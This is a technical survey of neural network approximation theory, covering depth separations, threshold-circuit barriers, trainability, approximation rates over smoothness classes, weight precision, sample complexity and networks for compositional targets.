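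The argument makes no assumption about the size of the weights, but it needs exact outputs because rational combinations of the other values come arbitrarily close to any number. Krishnan and Mossel show why a similar result for yes-or-no outputs would be hard to obtain. If z is a whole number, max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z) is 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z < 0, so two ReLU neurons can replace a gate that tests whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. A ReLU network can therefore simulate any circuit of threshold gates with only about twice the depth. If polynomial-size ReLU networks of every fixed depth could not compute some explicit yes-or-no function, then polynomial-size threshold circuits of every fixed depth could not compute it either, and finding such a function is a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

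## What the impossibility proofs assume

Safran's proof that one more hidden layer can save exponentially many neurons uses copies of a tent that are exponentially small compared with the distances between them. Enlarging the input space gives the copies a reasonable size but moves them exponentially far from the origin. Many depth separations involve a similar trade-off between the radius of the input region, the target's Lipschitz constant and the required accuracy.

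### One ratio for three scales

For exact representation, *Every Layer Counts* combines the scales into the ratio

R·K / I

where R is the largest distance of an input from the origin, K is the target's Lipschitz constant and I is its output range, the difference between its largest and smallest values. The target needs a distance of at least I/K to cross its range once, so it can cross it at most 2RK/I times along a diameter of the region. A small ratio therefore rules out rapid oscillation.

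Rescaling the input or output does not change the ratio. Stretching the input space by a factor of 2 and replacing f(x) with f(x/2) doubles R and halves K. A network for the old target computes the new one once we halve its first-layer weights. Doubling the target's output doubles both K and I, and we only need to double the network's output weights and output constant. Neither change affects the number of layers or neurons. When the network only has to approximate the target, the tolerated error ε replaces I, because doubling the output also doubles the error.

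| Target | R | K | I | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten composed tents on the unit interval | 1 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Safran's hierarchy, against two hidden layers | 2^Θ(d³) | about 1 | 1 | 2^Θ(d³) |
| Safran's exact example on the cube | √d | at most 2√d | 1 | at most 2d |

Θ(d³) means a quantity between two constant multiples of d³. With 30 inputs, the exact example has a ratio of at most 60, although a network with two hidden layers needs exponential width to compute it exactly.

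### Fixing all three scales

Eldan and Shamir (2016) and Daniely (2017) separated one hidden layer from two using target functions that oscillate faster as the number of inputs d grows. Daniely's is essentially sin(2πd³‖x‖²). Dividing it by d³ keeps its Lipschitz constant bounded, but the proof then shows only that one-hidden-layer networks of less than exponential width can't reach errors below about 1/d³. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) therefore asked whether one hidden layer still needs exponential width if the radius, the Lipschitz constant and the accuracy all stay constant while d grows.

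For radial functions, which depend only on the distance from the origin, the answer is no. One hidden layer of width (d/ε)^(C/ε⁹), for a constant C, approximates every radial function with Lipschitz constant 1 to within ε at every point of the unit ball. The proof starts with neurons that have random directions and an exponential activation. Their average is nearly the same in all directions, so it is nearly a function of ‖x‖. Weighted sums of such averages give ‖x‖², ‖x‖⁴ and so on, and polynomials in ‖x‖² approximate any continuous function of the distance. Each step only adds networks with one hidden layer, so the result also has one hidden layer. Finally, the proof replaces the exponential neurons with ReLU neurons.

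The width is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but the degree is C·10⁹ for an error of 0.1. If d is fixed instead, a width polynomial in 1/ε is enough. Safran and colleagues also proved that no width polynomial in both d and 1/ε is enough in general. For the cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), under a suitable input distribution, one hidden layer needs exponential width to reach an error of order 1/d⁶.

*Depth Separations in Neural Networks: Separating the Dimension from the Accuracy* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) later showed that other functions remain hard. It separates networks with one hidden layer from networks with two when approximating a function with a constant Lipschitz constant to constant accuracy on the unit ball. The proof starts from a lower bound for threshold circuits and assumes that the shallow network's weights are at most exponential in d.

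### How the input distribution changes the answer

Under uniformly distributed inputs, functions with a small Lipschitz constant become easy to approximate in high dimensions. In the cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, opposite corners are 2√d apart, so with 100 inputs the values of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can differ by as much as 20. But by Poincaré's inequality, its standard deviation under uniform inputs is at most 2/π ≈ 0.64 for any d. Approximating the function by its mean therefore gives a root-mean-square error of at most 0.64.

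Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, proved that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any target with a fixed Lipschitz constant, radial or not, to any fixed accuracy. They write the target as a sum of waves. A small Lipschitz constant keeps the high-frequency waves small, so dropping them adds little error. Each remaining wave varies in a single direction, so it can be written as an average of ReLU neurons. A large enough random sample of neurons then approximates the whole sum, and only the output weights depend on the target.

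The number of neurons is exponential in

min( (K²/ε²)·log(dε²/K² + 2), d·log(K²/(ε²d) + 2) )

up to a constant factor. If K/ε is constant, this gives a polynomial in d whose degree is proportional to K²/ε². If K/ε grows like √d, the number is exponential in d. Hsu and colleagues also proved that networks with random first-layer weights need about this many neurons for some targets. The reason is that r fixed neurons can produce only an r-dimensional space of functions, which cannot lie close to most members of a much larger family of mutually orthogonal waves. A network that can choose its first-layer weights may need fewer.

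These results concern the average error under one distribution. Another distribution can concentrate on regions where uniform inputs almost never fall, and Safran's hierarchy depends on this. If we rescale its inputs to fit in a box of constant size, they lie in small cubes that take up almost none of the box's volume.

Targets can also be hard to approximate under an ordinary distribution if they oscillate quickly. In *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026) used d independent standard normal inputs and the target sin(4π√d·‖x‖²). Since ‖x‖² has a standard deviation of √(2d), the sine completes about 2.8d cycles within one standard deviation, or 283 cycles when d = 100. If the weights are at most proportional to d, one hidden layer needs a width of at least about 2^(d/4)/d² to reach a small constant error. Two hidden layers need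 a width of about d^(7/2).

The proof relies on the target being the same in all directions, which means that only the average of a neuron over all rotations can correlate with it. Averaging shrinks the parts of the neuron's output that have polynomial degree d or higher by a factor of about 2^(d/4). The target oscillates too quickly for polynomials of lower degree to approximate, so each neuron contributes almost nothing, and because the weights are bounded, a few neurons cannot make up for this. The proof has been checked in Lean.

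The main separations between one and two hidden layers make different assumptions:

| Separation | Inputs | Weights of the shallow network | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | spread over all of space, with heavy tails | unrestricted | oscillates faster as d grows |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant | unit ball | at most exponential in d | constant Lipschitz constant |
| Bortolotto and colleagues | standard normal | less than exponential in d | oscillates faster as d grows |
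| *Every Layer Counts* | cubes at exponential distance | unrestricted | Lipschitz constant 1 |

Cutting off the tails of Eldan and Shamir's distribution does not extend their proof to a bounded region. The output of a network with unrestricted weights can grow so steeply that almost all of the network's error lies in the tails, and the proof then gives no bound on the error in the region that remains.

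### The threshold-circuit barrier

Krishnan and Mossel's simulation of threshold gates showed why separations for yes-or-no functions are hard to prove. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, found a similar obstacle for real-valued inputs and outputs. They assume that nearly all inputs lie in a box of polynomial size, that the input distribution is not concentrated in extremely small regions, and that the target's values are polynomially bounded.

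Suppose that, under these assumptions, polynomial-width ReLU networks with h ≥ 3 hidden layers cannot approximate some target, but polynomial-width networks with some larger fixed number of hidden layers can. Then a similar gap provably exists between threshold circuits with h − 2 hidden layers and those with some larger fixed number.

The proof turns a ReLU network into a threshold circuit in three steps:

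1. Round the inputs to a fine grid. This could change the output a great deal, because the network may be very steep in places. But along any coordinate axis the output has at most P pieces, with P polynomial in d, and one can clip it to stay between −B and B. A piece steeper than s is then at most 2B/s long, so all the steep pieces together cover a length of at most 2BP/s. For large s, rounding rarely crosses one of them.
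2. Replace the weights with fractions that take only polynomially many bits to write down.
3. Carry out the network's additions and multiplications on these bits. Threshold circuits of polynomial size can do this with a few layers for each layer of the original network.

Apart from the layers that convert numbers to bits and back, the new network is a threshold circuit. If threshold circuits with h − 2 hidden layers could replace all deeper ones of fixed depth, compressing this circuit would give a ReLU network with h hidden layers, contradicting the assumption that the target is out of reach. The construction also shows that very large weights add little, since we can replace a network with h hidden layers and any weights by one with 3h + 5 hidden layers and polynomially bounded weights.

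The case h = 3 would settle whether threshold circuits with one hidden layer and arbitrary weights are weaker than deeper ones, and h = 4 would settle the same question for two hidden layers. Both are long-standing open problems. From h = 5 onwards, the natural-proofs barrier of Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich is a further obstacle. They showed that most known methods for proving lower bounds cannot work against circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, and threshold circuits with three hidden layers can probably compute them.

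A separation would require a lower bound that exceeds every polynomial, and current bounds are far from that. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, proved that a circuit with one hidden layer needs about n^2.5 gates to compute a certain function of n bits, the first improvement in a decade. For two hidden layers, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites a bound of about n^1.5, which applies only to polynomially bounded weights.

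Safran's hierarchy avoids the barrier because its inputs lie at exponential distance from the origin. Rescaling them to a box of constant size would concentrate them in exponentially small cubes, which violates the other assumption about the distribution. The barrier also doesn't apply to separating two hidden layers from three, and Safran suggests this as the most promising case for a proof with well-scaled inputs. Such a proof cannot use radial targets if the input distribution is also radial, because Vardi and Shamir proved that, under their assumptions, two hidden layers of polynomial width can approximate any radial target that some larger fixed number of layers can.

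### When gradient descent cannot find the deep network

A deep network that can compute a hard function is useful in practice only if training can find its weights. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies this problem for fractals such as the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining part, and so on. A network with 2n hidden layers of width 10 can separate points in the intervals that remain after n steps from points in the gaps. At any fixed depth, the width must grow exponentially with n, because the network needs a separate linear region for each of these 2^n intervals.

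A network that has learned only the first j steps correctly classifies every point in the set and in the gaps removed by those steps. Suppose half of the examples lie in the set. If 90% of the others lie in the largest gap, a network that has learned only this gap is 95% accurate. If they all lie in the smallest gaps, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. For one such distribution, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient-based training is likely to fail when the examples concentrate on the fine details. They conjectured that, in general, gradient methods cannot train a deep network to learn a distribution that shallow networks cannot approximate.

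Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved part of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021). A network weakly approximates a target if it does better than a constant output of zero by at least the reciprocal of some polynomial. If networks with two hidden layers cannot weakly approximate the target, gradient descent on a deep network barely reduces the loss in any polynomial number of steps.

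This happens because the gradient becomes tiny. For a target with values 1 and −1, each component of the gradient at the start of training is, up to sign, the average of the product of the target and the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight. At a standard random initialization, this derivative is a Lipschitz function of the input, so a wide enough network with two hidden layers can approximate it. If the average were not tiny, that network would also weakly approximate the target.

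A calculation with one input shows how small the gradient can be. Let the target alternate between 1 and −1 on 2^n equal intervals between 0 and 1, like a composed tent rounded to two values. When the target is multiplied by a function with Lipschitz constant K and averaged, neighbouring intervals nearly cancel, and each pair contributes at most K·2^(−2n). There are 2^(n−1) pairs, so the average is at most K·2^(−n)/2. For n = 30 this is less than K divided by two billion. A deep network can represent this target exactly, but the gradient gives almost no information about which way to change the weights.

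The theorem requires smooth activations, so it does not directly cover ReLU networks. It also assumes exact gradients averaged over the whole distribution, whereas training on one example at a time can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm, as Malach and colleagues point out. The two-layer network in their condition may have width exponential in d, which restricts the theorem to targets with a Lipschitz constant exponential in d. Hsu and colleagues showed that their own construction allows one hidden layer instead of two in this condition. The theorem does not appear to cover Eldan and Shamir's target or similar ones, because a small network with one hidden layer seems able to approximate them weakly.

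A function can also be easy to represent but hard to learn. One example is the product of an unknown subset of n inputs, each 1 or −1. A network with one hidden layer can compute any such product, but Malach and colleagues show that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the whole family. These algorithms use approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Different products are uncorrelated, so a wrong guess gives no hint of the right subset.

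### Hard functions that deeper networks do learn

The indicator function of a ball, which is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside, is hard to approximate with one hidden layer only when the error must be below about 1/d⁴, where d is the input dimension. Small networks with one hidden layer may still approximate it less accurately. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, proved that a network with two hidden layers can learn it. In earlier experiments by Safran and Shamir, networks with two hidden layers learned such functions better than networks with one, even when the shallower ones had many more weights.

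Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, went beyond two hidden layers. Their inputs are d numbers equal to 1 or −1, and the target adds up products on several levels. With eight inputs the levels are

- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

and each level has a weight that gives it an equal share of the target's mean square. The network learns one level per layer. Each layer multiplies pairs of inputs and products found so far, tests which results correlate with the target, and passes those on. This chains together simple learning problems, an idea developed in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026). With 1,024 inputs there are 2^1,024 possible products, but each layer has to test only about 2.1 million.

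This is compatible with the theorem about vanishing gradients. With 1,024 inputs there are ten levels, and a small network with one hidden layer can compute the lowest one, which removes a tenth of the squared error. The target is therefore easy to approximate weakly, and learning each level helps the network learn the next. Training on only the product of all 1,024 inputs would provide no such help.

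Ren and colleagues also proved that networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial width have an error of at least 1/4 on such targets once d is large enough. Their proof approximates any such network with a polynomial of degree far below √d, whereas much of the target consists of products of √d or more inputs. The proof requires smooth activations and weight matrices whose norm, the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector, is at most d^c for a very small c.

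With two hidden layers, c must be below 1/4,096, so the theorem covers networks with a norm of 2 only when d exceeds 2^4,096. Without these conditions, one hidden layer is enough. The product of s inputs equal to 1 or −1 depends only on their sum, which has s + 1 possible values, and s ReLU neurons can compute a zigzag function that matches the product at each of them. For 1,024 inputs, 10,240 neurons with first-layer weights of 1 compute the whole target exactly, though the norm of their weight matrix is above 1,000. The result therefore separates deep networks only from shallow ones with small weights. The training method that learns the target is layerwise coordinate descent, which differs from the gradient descent used in practice.

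## Approximation error over whole classes of functions

A depth separation concerns one carefully built target. The measure that Mhaskar and Poggio recommend covers every function in a class K at once. It is the worst-case error

E(K, V) = sup over f in K of error(f, V)

where V is again the set of functions an architecture can compute, and sup is the largest value, or the limit if no f attains it. Theorists let the architecture grow and ask how fast E falls with the number of weights.

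V may not contain a closest function. For example, the steep ramp k·max(0, x) − k·max(0, x − 1/k) gets closer on average to a jump at x = 0 as k grows, but no ReLU network computes the jump. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, point out that this is typical of parametric models. In such cases the error approaches its infimum only as some weights grow without limit.

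### Smoothness and the grid count

If K contains every continuous function with values between −1 and 1, the worst-case error E stays at 1 for every architecture, because some function in K oscillates too fast for the network to approximate. Approximating every function by the constant 0 does equally well. A convergence rate requires a smaller K. The usual choice is a smoothness class, which contains all functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order s lie between −1 and 1. With s = 1 the class limits values and slopes, and with s = 2 it also limits how fast the slopes change.

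Cut the cube into N^d cells of side 1/N. In each cell, replace the function with its Taylor polynomial of degree s − 1 around the centre. No point of the cell is further than 1/(2N) from the centre in any coordinate, so the error is at most d^s/(s!·(2N)^s), a constant times N^(−s). Each polynomial has a fixed number of coefficients, so the total number of parameters M is a constant times N^d. N therefore grows like M^(1/d), and the error falls like

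M^(−s/d)

For s = 2 and d = 2, each cell needs three numbers, a value and two slopes, and the error is at most 1/(2N²). A 10 × 10 grid uses 300 numbers and has an error of at most 0.005, while a 20 × 20 grid uses 1,200 numbers and has an error of at most 0.00125. The error bound is proportional to 1/M, so halving it takes twice as many parameters.

For s = 2 and d = 100, the rate is M^(−1/50), so halving the error takes 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many parameters. The error bound is now 1,250/N², which falls below 1 only when N reaches 36 and the grid has more than 10^155 cells. For smaller N, the method guarantees nothing better than approximating every function by 0. Extra smoothness can offset extra inputs because the exponent depends only on the ratio d/s, which Mhaskar and Poggio call the effective dimension of the class.

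### Direct, width and converse theorems

Mhaskar and Poggio distinguish three kinds of theorem about such rates. A direct theorem gives an upper bound, showing that the error falls at least as fast as some rate for every target in the class. A width theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case error over the class, which holds for every method that summarises the target in M numbers that depend continuously on it and builds an approximation from them. A converse theorem shows that if the error for a single function falls fast enough, that function is smooth.

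On a sphere, the error of the best polynomial approximation of degree n falls like n^(−γ) if and only if the target function has smoothness γ.

Yarotsky proved a direct theorem for ReLU networks in 2016: for every s, d and ε, there is an architecture with on the order of ln(1/ε) layers and ε^(−d/s)·ln(1/ε) weights that approximates every function in the smoothness class to within ε. The network blends the Taylor polynomials of neighbouring cells, because a ReLU network cannot jump at a cell border. Around each grid point it computes a weight that equals 1 nearby and falls linearly to 0 before the next grid point, and these weights add up to 1 everywhere. Each term of the blended sum is a product of such weights and powers of the inputs. A small deep subnetwork computes this product using the multiplication that Yarotsky derived from his construction of x². Only the output weights depend on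 the target function, and they are its Taylor coefficients.

The logarithmic factor in the number of weights comes from giving every term its own multiplication subnetwork. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) removes it by computing the polynomial once for all cells, which gives exactly the rate W^(−s/d) for W weights.

Very smooth targets require the growing depth. A ReLU network with L hidden layers needs on the order of ε^(−1/(2L)) neurons to approximate any curved target. When s > 2Ld, this is more than Yarotsky's ε^(−d/s), even with its logarithmic factor. For example, with one input and s = 4, a network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(−1/2) neurons, while Yarotsky's deep network needs about ε^(−1/4).

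A converse theorem based on smoothness is impossible for deep ReLU networks. The tent functions T_k composed k times give x(1 − x) = T₁/4 + T₂/16 + T₃/64 + …, which is Yarotsky's construction of x². Daubechies and colleagues consider what happens when the coefficients shrink by halves instead of quarters:

T₁/2 + T₂/4 + T₃/8 + …

The Takagi function is the sum of 2^(−k) T_k over k ≥ 1, where T_k is the hat function composed with itself k times. Every T_k lies between 0 and 1, so stopping after m terms leaves an error of at most 2^(−m). Twenty terms, with two or three neurons each, come within one millionth. The error falls exponentially even though the function, while continuous, has no derivative at any point. Daubechies and colleagues add that nobody has a complete description of the functions that ReLU networks approximate at a given rate, even for one input.

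Mhaskar and Poggio do prove a converse theorem for a smoother activation obtained by averaging products of absolute-value neurons over a sphere. The theorem covers smoothness below 3, and they measure a network by the smallest distance between its neurons' weight vectors, not by the number of neurons.

### Why continuous weights cannot beat the grid

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved a lower bound on the nonlinear widths of smoothness classes in 1989, and Yarotsky applied it to ReLU networks. If the weights depend continuously on the target function, a network needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/s) weights to approximate every function in the class to within error ε, where d is the number of inputs and s is the order of smoothness.

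The case of one input and s = 1 shows why. Suppose a rule assigns 99 weights to each target, and the weights change continuously with the target. The class contains every function made of 100 tents side by side between 0 and 1, each 1/100 wide and pointing up or down with height at most 1/200, because the slopes are at most 1. The functions whose tallest tent has height exactly 1/200 correspond to the surface of a cube in 100 dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from this surface to lists of 99 numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. The rule therefore gives some function f and its negative −f the same network. At the peak of the tallest tent, f and −f are 1/100 apart, so the network misses one of them by at least 1/200.

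Joining 99 equally spaced points of the target with straight lines gives an error of at most 1/196, which is close to the limit. With d inputs and smoothness s, a bump that fits into a cell of side 1/N can be at most about N^(−s) high, because making a function N times narrower multiplies its s-th derivatives by N^s. The same argument with W + 1 bumps gives an error of at least a constant times W^(−s/d).

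### Twice the exponent

This theorem does not cover discontinuous rules, but another limit applies to them. Take N^d grid points and let the target have a bump of height h, about N^(−s), at any subset of them. If an architecture can approximate all these targets to within h/3, thresholding its output at h/2 gives every on–off pattern at the grid points. The largest number of points for which an architecture can produce every pattern is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is at most a constant times W² for a ReLU network with W weights. N^d is therefore at most of order W², and the error is at least of order W^(−2s/d), with an exponent twice that of the grid method.

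Very deep networks reach this limit by storing many numbers in one weight. Take a target with one input and slopes between −1 and 1. Divide the interval into 100 parts, and each part into 100 steps of length 1/10,000. At every step, round the target down to a multiple of 1/10,000. From one step to the next, the rounded value rises by one unit, falls by one unit or stays the same, so each part needs a starting value and 100 digits with three possibilities each. A single weight can hold all 100 digits in base 3. The network selects the weight for the part that contains x and reads its digits one after another, multiplying by 3 and splitting off the whole number each time. It adds the changes to the starting value until it reaches x. The result is within 0.0002 of the target, and the number of weights is some constant times 100, whereas a grid would store 10,000 values.

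Reading a digit takes a fixed number of layers. With A parts and B digits in each, the network has on the order of A + B weights and AB steps. For a fixed A + B, AB is largest when A = B, so a network with W weights can have a number of steps proportional to W². Putting more digits into each weight would add more weights for reading than it removes from storage.

*Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2017) first showed that letting the weights change discontinuously with the target function reduces the error for such targets by at least a logarithmic factor. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) then proved the doubled exponent for s up to 1. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended it to every s and showed that a plain network of width 2d + 10 comes within a logarithmic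 factor of the fastest rate for all s. The depth has to grow almost in proportion to W. With s = 2 and d = 100, the doubled exponent means that halving the error takes 2^25 times as many weights, about 34 million, instead of 10^15.

The weights jump because a slight change in the target can cross a rounding threshold and change one of their digits. A change in the first digit shifts a weight by a third of its range. By the width theorem, no other encoding can avoid such jumps and keep the faster rate. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk suspect that gradient-based training would rarely find such weights.

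*Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) points out that the width theorem covers the worst case, so most functions that occur in practice might still allow a better rate with weights that depend continuously on the target. Yarotsky cites a proof that the best weights can depend discontinuously on the target even with one hidden layer.

The benefit of letting the choice of neurons jump as the target changes depends on the class of functions. For functions on a q-dimensional sphere that are weighted averages of absolute-value neurons, Mhaskar and Poggio cite a rate of N^(−2/q) when the choice varies continuously with the target. For q = 1,024, this is about N^(−0.002). If the choice may jump, the bound improves to about N^(−0.5), because the neurons can then be chosen to suit the target.

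### The worst function and the choice of norm

The rate for a class describes its hardest members, and others can need far fewer neurons. With 100 inputs, the average of the squares, (x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²)/100, belongs to the class with s = 2. The deep construction approximates each square to within one millionth using 18 neurons, so 1,800 neurons approximate the average to the same accuracy. The grid method needs more than 10^155 cells before it guarantees any accuracy. Functions composed of pieces that each take few variables can avoid the curse of dimensionality in a similar way.

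*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) criticises smoothness-based theory because its classical bounds do not predict that networks approximate some elementary functions easily but struggle with more complicated ones. The paper proposes classifying target functions by their computational complexity instead.

The hardest function can also differ for every network size, which leaves open whether any single function stays hard as networks grow. Yarotsky shows that, for every s and d, the class contains a function that needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/(9s)) neurons for a sequence of errors ε shrinking to zero, even if the architecture is designed for that function.

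The rates above measure error as the largest gap between the network and the target at any point. If the network's slopes must also match the target's, the grid must be finer, because the slope of the Taylor remainder in a cell is of order N^(−(s−1)) rather than N^(−s). With s = 2 and d = 2, the error in the slopes falls like M^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many parameters, whereas halving the error in the values takes twice as many. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in W^(s,p) norms* (2019) proves upper and lower bounds with this trade-off.

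### Precision

Counting weights ignores how many digits each weight needs. In the example above, each coded weight must be accurate to about 3^(−100), or 2 × 10^(−48), which takes 159 bits, while a standard double-precision number has 53 bits of precision.

The bumps also show how much information the weights need in total. The class contains at least 2^(N^d) functions that a network with error ε must tell apart, where N is about ε^(−1/s), so the weights must hold on the order of ε^(−d/s) bits between them. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk compare how different networks spread these bits. For one input, s = 1 and an error of 1/10,000, their formulas give roughly the following, leaving out constant factors:

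| Network | Weights that depend on the target | Bits in each |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, depth of order log(1/ε) | 10,000 | 13 |
| ReLU, fastest rate | 100 | 100 |
| ReLU and periodic neurons | 1 | 130,000 |

The last row describes networks that can also apply a periodic function such as sine. Multiplying a weight by 2^k and applying a function with period 1 removes the weight's first k binary digits, so the network can reach a distant digit without reading all the earlier ones. The network's error falls like e^(−c√W), for a constant c, which is faster than any power of 1/W. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk doubt that anyone could build such a network, because its neurons would have to compute a periodic function exactly.

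With an artificial activation, a network can reach any accuracy without growing. The polynomials with rational coefficients can be listed as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. One such activation contains a copy of each p_j, shifted to lie between 2j and 2j + 1, with connecting pieces in the gaps. A neuron that adds 2j to its input x then computes p_j(x) for x between 0 and 1. These polynomials come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on that interval, so one neuron with one adjustable constant can approximate any such function. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus extended the idea to d inputs in 1999, using a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov that builds every continuous function of several variables from functions of one variable and addition. They found a smooth, increasing activation for which 9d + 3 neurons can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. Petersen and Zech (2025), in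 *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, call such activations superexpressive. With them, the number of weights gives no information about the target function, because all the information is in the digits of the weights.

One remedy is to count bits as well as neurons, as *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) does. Another is to measure the size of the weights. Ongie and Parhi assign each function the smallest weight size, such as the smallest sum of squared weights, of any network that computes it. For the steep ramp that approximates a jump, this value increases as k grows, although the network always has two neurons.

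### The number of samples

Approximation theorems assume that the whole target function is known when the weights are chosen, whereas training uses a finite sample. *Expressivity of deep neural networks* bounds the expected loss of a trained network by the sum of three terms: the smallest expected loss the architecture allows, twice the largest gap between the average loss on the sample and the expected loss, and the amount by which the trained network's average loss on the sample exceeds the smallest the architecture can reach. The rates in this section concern only the first term.

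Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, asked whether a function that small networks approximate well is also easy to recover from samples. A function belongs to their class if, for every n, some network with n non-zero weights approximates it to within n^(−α). A large α means the error falls quickly as the network grows. They allow any algorithm, including gradient descent, that uses only the function's values at m points.

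Any m sample points in the d-dimensional cube leave a gap with a radius of about m^(−1/d). A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute a narrow spike that fits into the gap and is zero everywhere else. An algorithm that relies on these samples receives only zeros, as it would for the constant function 0, so its worst-case error on one of the two functions is at least half the spike's height.

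The height depends on how steep the network can be. Suppose the weights are bounded by a constant and the network has two hidden layers. With n weights its slope is then at most about n. Membership in the class limits the height to about n^(−α), since smaller networks must also approximate the spike. A spike of that height and radius m^(−1/d) has slope n^(−α)·m^(1/d). Setting this equal to n gives a height of

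m^(−α/(d(α + 1)))

Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that this is the exact rate for the best possible algorithm. For ten inputs and α = 1, the error falls like m^(−1/20), where m is the number of samples. Halving the error takes twice as many weights but about a million times as many samples. However large α is, the error never falls faster than m^(−1/d), and if the depth is unlimited, no algorithm achieves a rate m^(−β) with β > 0.

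The gap is smaller for the average squared error. The root-mean-square error can fall almost like m^(−1/2) in any dimension if α is large, but never faster than m^(−3/2). Smoothness classes have no such gap, because the error of recovering a function from m samples falls like m^(−s/d), as fast as the error of approximating it with m parameters. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) extends the comparison to neural operators, which map one function to another.

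With noisy samples, a larger network approximates the target better but also fits more of the noise. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, builds on a bound by Max Farrell and colleagues, in which the mean squared error is at most about

W·L/n + ε²

up to constants and logarithms, for n samples, W weights, L layers and approximation error ε. Yarotsky's direct theorem gives ε of order W^(−s/d) with only logarithmic depth. The two terms balance when W is about n^(d/(2s + d)), and the squared error is then about n^(−2s/(2s + d)). Apart from logarithms, this is the best rate that any method can achieve on the class. Tang's contribution is a narrower version of Yarotsky's network, which extends the result to ordinary fully connected networks. With s = 2, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as many samples for two inputs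 and 67 million times as many for 100.

The doubled exponent does not reduce the number of samples the bound requires. A network that reaches it has only about ε^(−d/(2s)) weights but about as many layers, so W·L is again about ε^(−d/s). Tang's theorem also assumes that the weights exactly minimise the loss on the sample, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

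## Targets built from simpler functions

Smoothness alone does little to make a target with many inputs easier to approximate. With 100 inputs and two derivatives, halving the error takes 2^50 times as many parameters. Mhaskar and Poggio propose also assuming that the target can be computed in steps that each combine only a few numbers.

### One graph for the target and the network

Mhaskar and Poggio draw the steps as a directed graph without cycles, with a constituent function at each node. The last node gives the value of the target. In the graph of

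f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = h₃(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄))

each of the three nodes has two inputs.

The network has the same graph as the target, but replaces the constituent function at each node with a subnetwork that has one hidden layer of N neurons. Joining the subnetworks gives an ordinary deep network, because the weighted sum at the end of one can merge with the weighted sums at the start of the next. For a balanced binary tree on eight inputs, the network has three hidden layers of 4N, 2N and N neurons.

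In *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, Mhaskar and Poggio (2016) expect vision to involve targets built from simpler functions because objects consist of parts, which consist of smaller parts, and nearby patches of an image are related at every scale. They also argue that a method for processing images should extend to larger images by adding more copies of the same simple blocks.

### How errors accumulate

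Suppose subnetworks g₁, g₂ and g₃ approximate h₁, h₂ and h₃, each to within ε. By the triangle inequality, the error of the whole network is at most

|h₃(h₁, h₂) − h₃(g₁, g₂)| + |h₃(g₁, g₂) − g₃(g₁, g₂)|

The first term is the difference between the values of h₃ at two nearby points. If changing either input of h₃ by δ changes its output by at most Lδ, this term is at most L(ε + ε). The second term is the error of g₃, which is at most ε. The total is at most (1 + 2L)ε, or 3ε when L = 1.

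The same step works at every node of a larger tree. If the two subtrees below a node have errors e₁ and e₂, the error at the node is at most ε + L(e₁ + e₂). A chain, in which each node combines the previous result with one new input, has only one inexact input per node, so its error goes from e to at most ε + Le. This gives the following bounds:

| L | Tree, 4 inputs | Tree, 8 inputs | Tree, 1,024 inputs | Chain, 1,024 inputs |
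|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2ε | 3ε | 10ε | 2ε |
| 1 | 3ε | 7ε | 1,023ε | 1,023ε |
| 2 | 5ε | 21ε | 349,525ε | 9 × 10^307 ε |

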